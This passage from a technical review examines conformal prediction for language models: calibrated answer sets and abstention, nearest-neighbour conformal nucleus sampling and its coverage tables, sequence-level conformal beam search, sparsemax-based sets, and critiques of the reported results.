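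Calibrating only on questions that have a right answer among the samples still guarantees 90% coverage for such questions. A user doesn't know whether a new question is one of them, so Azizi trains a classifier to predict this from the question alone. If a share rho of the questions the classifier accepts have no right answer among the samples, coverage for accepted questions is between 1 − alpha − rho and 1 − rho. With alpha = 0.1 and rho = 0.2, that is between 70% and 80%. In the experiments, average coverage was 74% for accepted questions and 65% for all questions.

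Another option is to let the set include "I don't know" and count this as correct when every sampled answer is wrong. By this measure, coverage reached 92% with Azizi's detector, which uses the sampled answers. However, the detector added "I don't know" to 46% of the sets, and only 57% of those additions were justified.

Azizi compared this with a rule based on *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), which estimates the probability of answers that sampling has not yet produced. The rule used the Good–Turing estimate, which relies on how many answers appeared only once, and it added the label to 88% of the sets. The estimate can also be too low. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, the estimate is zero, even though the right answer has not appeared.

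*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces prediction sets with a single answer or an abstention. The model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Calibration fixes how often the model answers, and a second bound covers how often those answers are right, which marginal coverage does not determine. Suppose a model would be right on 60% of questions if it answered them all, but it answers only half and keeps at least 75% of its right answers. Then at least 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 90% of the answers it gives are right.

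The second bound is less strict than Xu and colleagues suggest, because they treat the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its exact probability of being right. With 1,000 questions and 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. On six datasets, the answers their method kept were right 75% of the time on average, the best result among the methods they compared.

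The guarantees of Li, Azizi and Xu all assume exchangeable questions. Fixed weights could extend Li and colleagues' guarantee to shifted data, because their loss meets the conditions of Farinhas and colleagues' theorem. The coverage gap would then add to the error rate.

### The difficulty of estimating the gap

To calculate the coverage a weighted method guarantees, a user needs the total variation distances, which depend on unknown distributions. Farinhas and colleagues point out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, is easier to estimate and gives an upper limit on total variation distance. For example, a divergence of 0.02 means a distance of at most 0.1. But the divergence also has to be estimated from data, and they offer this approach only as a heuristic.

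Ulmer and colleagues say the gap is infeasible to compute for their method and recommend checking coverage by experiment. This requires labelled examples from the new data source, and anyone with enough of those could calibrate on them instead. Barber and colleagues leave open whether one can tell from the data when the gap is likely to be large.

In their 2024 survey, Campos and colleagues, including Farinhas, Zerva and Martins, list the gap among the open problems for text generation. They acknowledge that the gap is hard to estimate and that good ways to choose the weights are hard to find.

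## From 2024: Prediction sets for the next token in generated text

Working one token at a time keeps the number of candidates manageable, and many text generators already build a set of candidates at each step. A language model gives every token some probability, so sampling from the full distribution occasionally picks one that makes no sense. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, instead draws the next token from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, often 0.9.

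If the model's probabilities were accurate, a set with p = 0.9 would contain the human writer's next token at least 90% of the time. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) tested this on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with OPT, Meta's family of open language models. The sets contained the writer's token too rarely, so the models were overconfident, and the larger models slightly more so.

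Their conformal version replaces p with a calibrated threshold. The non-conformity score is the probability of the writer's token plus the probabilities of all tokens ranked above it. For example, if a model gives "sofa" 60%, "couch" 25% and "settee" 8%, and the writer used "settee", the score is 0.93. Ravfogel and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten groups by entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly, and computed a threshold for each group. Overconfidence was worst in the groups with the lowest entropy.

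Tokens in the same sentence depend on one another, which breaks exchangeability. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that this dependence fades with distance and should reduce coverage only slightly, but they cannot calculate by how much. Their better evidence is a second calibration that used only one random token from each sentence and gave similar results. Tokens from separate sentences are nearly independent, so the ordinary guarantee applies to a random token in a new sentence from the same source.

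### A new threshold for every token

Two contexts can have the same entropy and nothing else in common. Ulmer and colleagues therefore calibrate each token on contexts that resemble the current one. They first run the model over held-out texts, giving it the reference text up to each position. For every token, they store the non-conformity score and the hidden state, a list of numbers with which the model represents the context. Generating a token then takes four steps:

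1. A search program finds the 100 stored hidden states closest to the current one.
2. Each of these neighbours gets a weight of exp(−squared distance / tau), so an exact match has weight 1. A larger tau gives distant neighbours more weight.
3. The method computes the threshold, q-hat, from the neighbours' scores and weights by Barber and colleagues' weighted calibration, in which the new token has weight 1.
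4. It keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches q-hat, and samples the next token from them.

The result is nucleus sampling with a new p for every token.

Suppose 50 close neighbours have a weight of 0.8 each, and 50 more distant ones have a weight of 0.18 each. The weights sum to 49, and adding 1 gives 50. With alpha = 0.1, the threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of unnormalized weights reaches 45, which is 90% of 50. If 47 close neighbours and 40 distant ones have scores of 0.95 or less, their weights sum to 44.8, just short of 45. If the next score is 0.97 and belongs to a close neighbour, the sum rises to 45.6, so the threshold is 0.97. Suppose the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.60, "couch" 0.25, "settee" 0.08 and "bed" 0.05. The first three tokens sum to only 0.93, so the set also includes "bed". Ordinary nucleus sampling with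 p = 0.9 would have stopped at "settee".

When alpha is 0.1, the weights before normalization must sum to at least 9. If their sum is W, the normalized weights sum to W / (W + 1), which is below 0.9 whenever W is below 9. No score then qualifies as the threshold, and the set becomes the whole vocabulary. With 100 neighbours, the average weight must be at least 0.09, so tau must be large enough to give typical neighbours non-negligible weight. But a very large tau makes all the weights nearly equal, so the distances have almost no effect.

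### Coverage and set size

Ulmer and colleagues tested two sizes each of OPT and the translation model M2M100. They calibrated OPT on Wikipedia and tested it on other web pages. The table gives coverage and average set size with a 90% target, or p = 0.9 for nucleus sampling. The paper reports set sizes as shares of the vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for M2M100 and 50,000 for OPT.

| Model and task | Nucleus sampling | Conformal nucleus sampling | Nearest neighbours |
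|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100, 400 million parameters, German–English | 92.1%, 61,000 tokens | 99.5%, 120,000 | 83.3%, 22,000 |
| M2M100, 400 million, Japanese–English | 92.6%, 69,000 | 99.5%, 123,000 | 84.7%, 23,000 |
| M2M100, 1.2 billion, German–English | 83.4%, 49,000 | 99.9%, 127,000 | 88.7%, 32,000 |
| M2M100, 1.2 billion, Japanese–English | 79.6%, 54,000 | 100.0%, 127,000 | 89.0%, 38,000 |
| OPT, 350 million, open text | 89.1%, 2,500 | 99.1%, 45,000 | 94.3%, 8,500 |
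| OPT, 1.3 billion, open text | 89.5%, 2,500 | 99.1%, 44,000 | 95.4%, 10,000 |

The new method did best with the larger translation model, where it had higher coverage than nucleus sampling and smaller sets. With the smaller model, its German–English sets contained 17% of the vocabulary, compared with 48% for nucleus sampling, but its coverage was nine points lower. Nucleus sampling with a lower p would also have had smaller sets and lower coverage, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better. On open text, nucleus sampling came within a point of 90% coverage with sets less than a third as large as the new method's.

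Conformal nucleus sampling is a weak baseline here. With exchangeable data and few tied scores, a 90% target should give about 90% coverage, but its coverage was above 99% in every test. Rounding is one possible cause. If more than a tenth of the calibration scores round to 1, the threshold is 1 and the set includes almost the whole vocabulary.

The translation sets are surprisingly large for all three methods. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that such sets could offer a human translator a limited choice of next words, but a list of 22,000 is too long to use. Label smoothing, a common training technique, may be partly responsible. It teaches a translation model to give every token a little probability, so a set that extends to the unlikely tokens quickly grows to include thousands of them.

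Ulmer and colleagues also grouped the predictions by set size and found the group with the lowest coverage. For translation, coverage in that group was 60% to 76% with nearest neighbours and 0% to 41% with nucleus sampling. This measure is unstable, probably because some groups contain very few predictions. In an appendix test with OPT, it jumped from 0% with 50 neighbours to 80% with 75, while overall coverage barely changed.

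The appendix also casts doubt on the main coverage results. It repeats the test of the smaller translation model with the same alpha and number of neighbours, but coverage is 94.4% for German–English, compared with 83.3% in the main results, and 74.5% for Japanese–English, compared with 84.7%. The main text reports that coverage for translation missed the target by 8% or less, but the Japanese–English result in the appendix misses it by more than 15 points.

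Ulmer's doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), attributes the shortfall in the main results to differences between the calibration and test data. That would not explain why two runs of the same test disagree, but a different tau might. The researchers chose tau by random search, aiming for coverage close to 90% on part of the calibration data, and sometimes found the best value only within a very narrow range.

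Because of this search, coverage near 90% partly reflects tuning and is weak evidence for the theorem, which in any case requires weights that do not depend on the new context. At other targets, alpha controlled coverage poorly. With a target of 50%, coverage was 61% for German–English, 27% for Japanese–English and 72% for open text.

### Added noise and the meaning of a large set

Ulmer and colleagues imitated a shift in the data by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the models' internal representations. In open text generation, the nucleus sampling sets stayed about the same size and lost coverage, while the nearest-neighbour sets grew and their coverage stayed close to the target.

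Part of this growth may come directly from the weights. Noise tends to move a hidden state away from the stored ones, so the neighbours' weights shrink while the new token's weight stays at 1. The threshold then has to rise, even if the neighbours' scores are no higher. Larger sets are a sensible precaution in unfamiliar contexts. However, the test suits the method because the noise affects the same representations that the method uses to measure distance. A change of subject could alter which word is right without moving the hidden state far, and the sets might then stay too small.

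In the noise test for German–English with the smaller model, the rank correlation between entropy and set size was 0.87 for nucleus sampling. This is expected, because a flatter distribution needs more tokens to reach the same total probability. With nearest neighbours, the correlation was −0.14 without noise and −0.45 at the highest noise level, which is odd because it means the sets tended to be smaller where the model's distribution was more uncertain.

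Ulmer and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the sets reflect evidence from similar contexts as well as the model's own distribution. Overconfidence could produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 97%, but among the neighbours such choices are wrong more than a tenth of the time. The threshold then exceeds 0.97, and the set has to include some of the many unlikely tokens that share the remaining 3%.

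But the same paper also proposes set size as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Entropy is another such measure, and the two now tend to differ on which tokens are uncertain. Set size might be the better measure, since it draws on the model's past errors, but the paper does not compare how well the two predict mistakes.

### Quality of the generated text

The new method made almost no difference to output quality. On German–English translation with the smaller model, it scored 27.65 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, and nucleus sampling scored 27.63. Beam search, which extends several candidate translations in parallel and keeps the most probable, scored 28.53.

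The translation test was very unlikely to show a difference, because all the sampling methods used a temperature of 0.1. The temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a low value strongly favours the top token. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 25%, a temperature of 0.1 changes their relative shares to about 99.98% and 0.02%. The sampler then nearly always picks the first token, whatever else is in the set.

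One apparent exception is Japanese–English with the larger model, where nucleus sampling scored 10.61 and the new method 12.91. But the nucleus sampling figures are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the smaller model's on all three quality measures.

In open text generation, the researchers compared the output with human writing using MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1. The new method scored 0.92 with both OPT models, and nucleus sampling scored 0.91, a difference within the variation between runs. Ravfogel and colleagues had also found little benefit from conformal thresholds, with MAUVE scores of 0.933 and 0.920.

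### From tokens to sentences

All the coverage figures come from tests in which the model received the reference text up to the token being predicted. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, and there is no reference token to check against. An early mistake can also lead to contexts unlike any in the stored data.

Even with the reference text as prefix, 90% coverage per token does not guarantee high coverage of whole sentences. If misses are independent, the sets contain every token of a 20-token sentence only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Without independence, coverage could be worse: in ten-token sentences, the sets at each position could miss the token in a different tenth of the sentences, so that no sentence is fully covered.

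*Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) adapts beam search to guarantee coverage for whole sequences. At each step, the method keeps every partial sequence that scores above a threshold, which is calibrated only on examples that passed all earlier thresholds. Each calibration example is a complete input with its correct output, so dependence between tokens within an output does not invalidate the guarantee. Coverage after L steps is at least (1 − alpha)^L.

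Deutschmann and colleagues tested this method on chemical reactions, where a model predicts the product as a string of up to 50 tokens. With 99% coverage per step, the guarantee for the whole string is 60.5%. Observed coverage was 69.3%, with about four candidate strings per reaction. Raising the per-step coverage to 99.5% increased the guarantee to 77.8% and observed coverage to 80.6%, but also increased the average number of candidates to 47. The method suits tasks with a single correct output, and they consider it less suitable for ordinary language, where many continuations are acceptable.

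Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *CoVeR* that this guarantee weakens exponentially with length and that a single threshold per step can exclude rare but correct tokens. They group tokens with similar score distributions and give each group its own threshold, chosen to limit misses over the whole sequence. Their guarantee reaches 1 − alpha only asymptotically, so it can fall short with a finite calibration set. The earlier method can also guarantee 90% over 50 steps if each step has 99.8% coverage, but this requires even more candidates.

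Nearest-neighbour calibration requires the program to search the stored hidden states before every token, which Ulmer and colleagues identify as the main computational bottleneck. They used an approximate search that divides the stored states into 2,048 clusters and looks in only 32 of them. They also suggest that some tokens may need fewer neighbours than others.

### Sets made of nonzero probabilities

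The long tail of improbable tokens exists because softmax, the standard function for turning raw scores into probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In 2016, Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced sparsemax, an alternative that can. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (Campos, Cálem and colleagues, 2025, with Martins as senior author) shows that the labels to which sparsemax gives a nonzero probability form a conformal prediction set if the temperature has the right value.

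Writing z for a label's raw score, the non-conformity score is:

score of label y = sum of (z_k − z_y) over all labels k ranked above y

Sparsemax gives a label a nonzero probability exactly when this sum is less than the temperature. The user therefore computes the threshold q-hat from the calibration set in the usual way and uses it as the temperature.

Suppose three labels have raw scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0. The first has a non-conformity score of 0 because nothing ranks above it. The second has a score of 0.5, and the third has 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. If q-hat is 2, the set contains the first two. Sparsemax gives the same set when the raw scores are divided by 2, which makes them 1.5, 1.25 and 0.5. It subtracts the same amount from each and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the results add up to 1. Here it subtracts 0.875, which leaves probabilities of 0.625,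 0.375 and 0.

If the model's top label alone is right often enough to meet the coverage target, q-hat is 0. Dividing by a temperature of 0 is impossible, but as the temperature approaches 0, sparsemax assigns all the probability to the top label, which is the correct set in this case (unless there is a tie for the top label).

Campos and colleagues tested the method only on classification, using three image datasets and one dataset of newsgroup posts. Coverage was close to the target on all four, as the theorem predicts for random splits. Sparsemax generally produced larger sets than the simple score, which is one minus the model's probability, especially at high confidence levels. At a 99% target on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, more than 99% of sparsemax's sets contained at least 11 labels, compared with 28% for the simple score. A tuned version of entmax, a family of functions between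 softmax and sparsemax, produced sets about as small as the simple score's.

Choosing the next token is also a classification problem, so the same calculation would work there. But these tests don't show how large the sets would be with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and sparsemax does not restore exchangeability.

### Smaller sets with a restricted vocabulary

Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, shortened the tail by removing tokens before calibration. They used Google's Gemma-2B, which has a 256,000-token vocabulary, and the same kind of score as Ravfogel and colleagues. With the full vocabulary, coverage was 91.2% and the average set had 847 tokens. They then excluded 78% of the vocabulary, mostly tokens that never received a probability above 0.001% on separate validation data. This reduced the average to 142 tokens,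 and lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduced it to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage.

These sets are much smaller than Ulmer and colleagues' 8,500 tokens for OPT, but the task was easier. The model read a passage and a question, and the target was only the first token of the answer. Using one token per question also makes exchangeability more plausible than it is for running text. Still, 847 tokens is 0.3% of the vocabulary, which suggests that standard conformal sets can be much smaller than those in Ulmer and colleagues' comparison.

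The 4.3-token result is questionable because coverage fell to 76.4% when Kotla and Kotla lowered the temperature without restricting the vocabulary. Conformal calibration should give about 90% or more at any fixed temperature if the user recomputes the threshold at that temperature. With 3,000 calibration examples and 2,000 test examples, chance cannot explain such a large shortfall. Kotla and Kotla may have reused a threshold from another temperature or made another calibration error, which could also affect the 4.3-token result.
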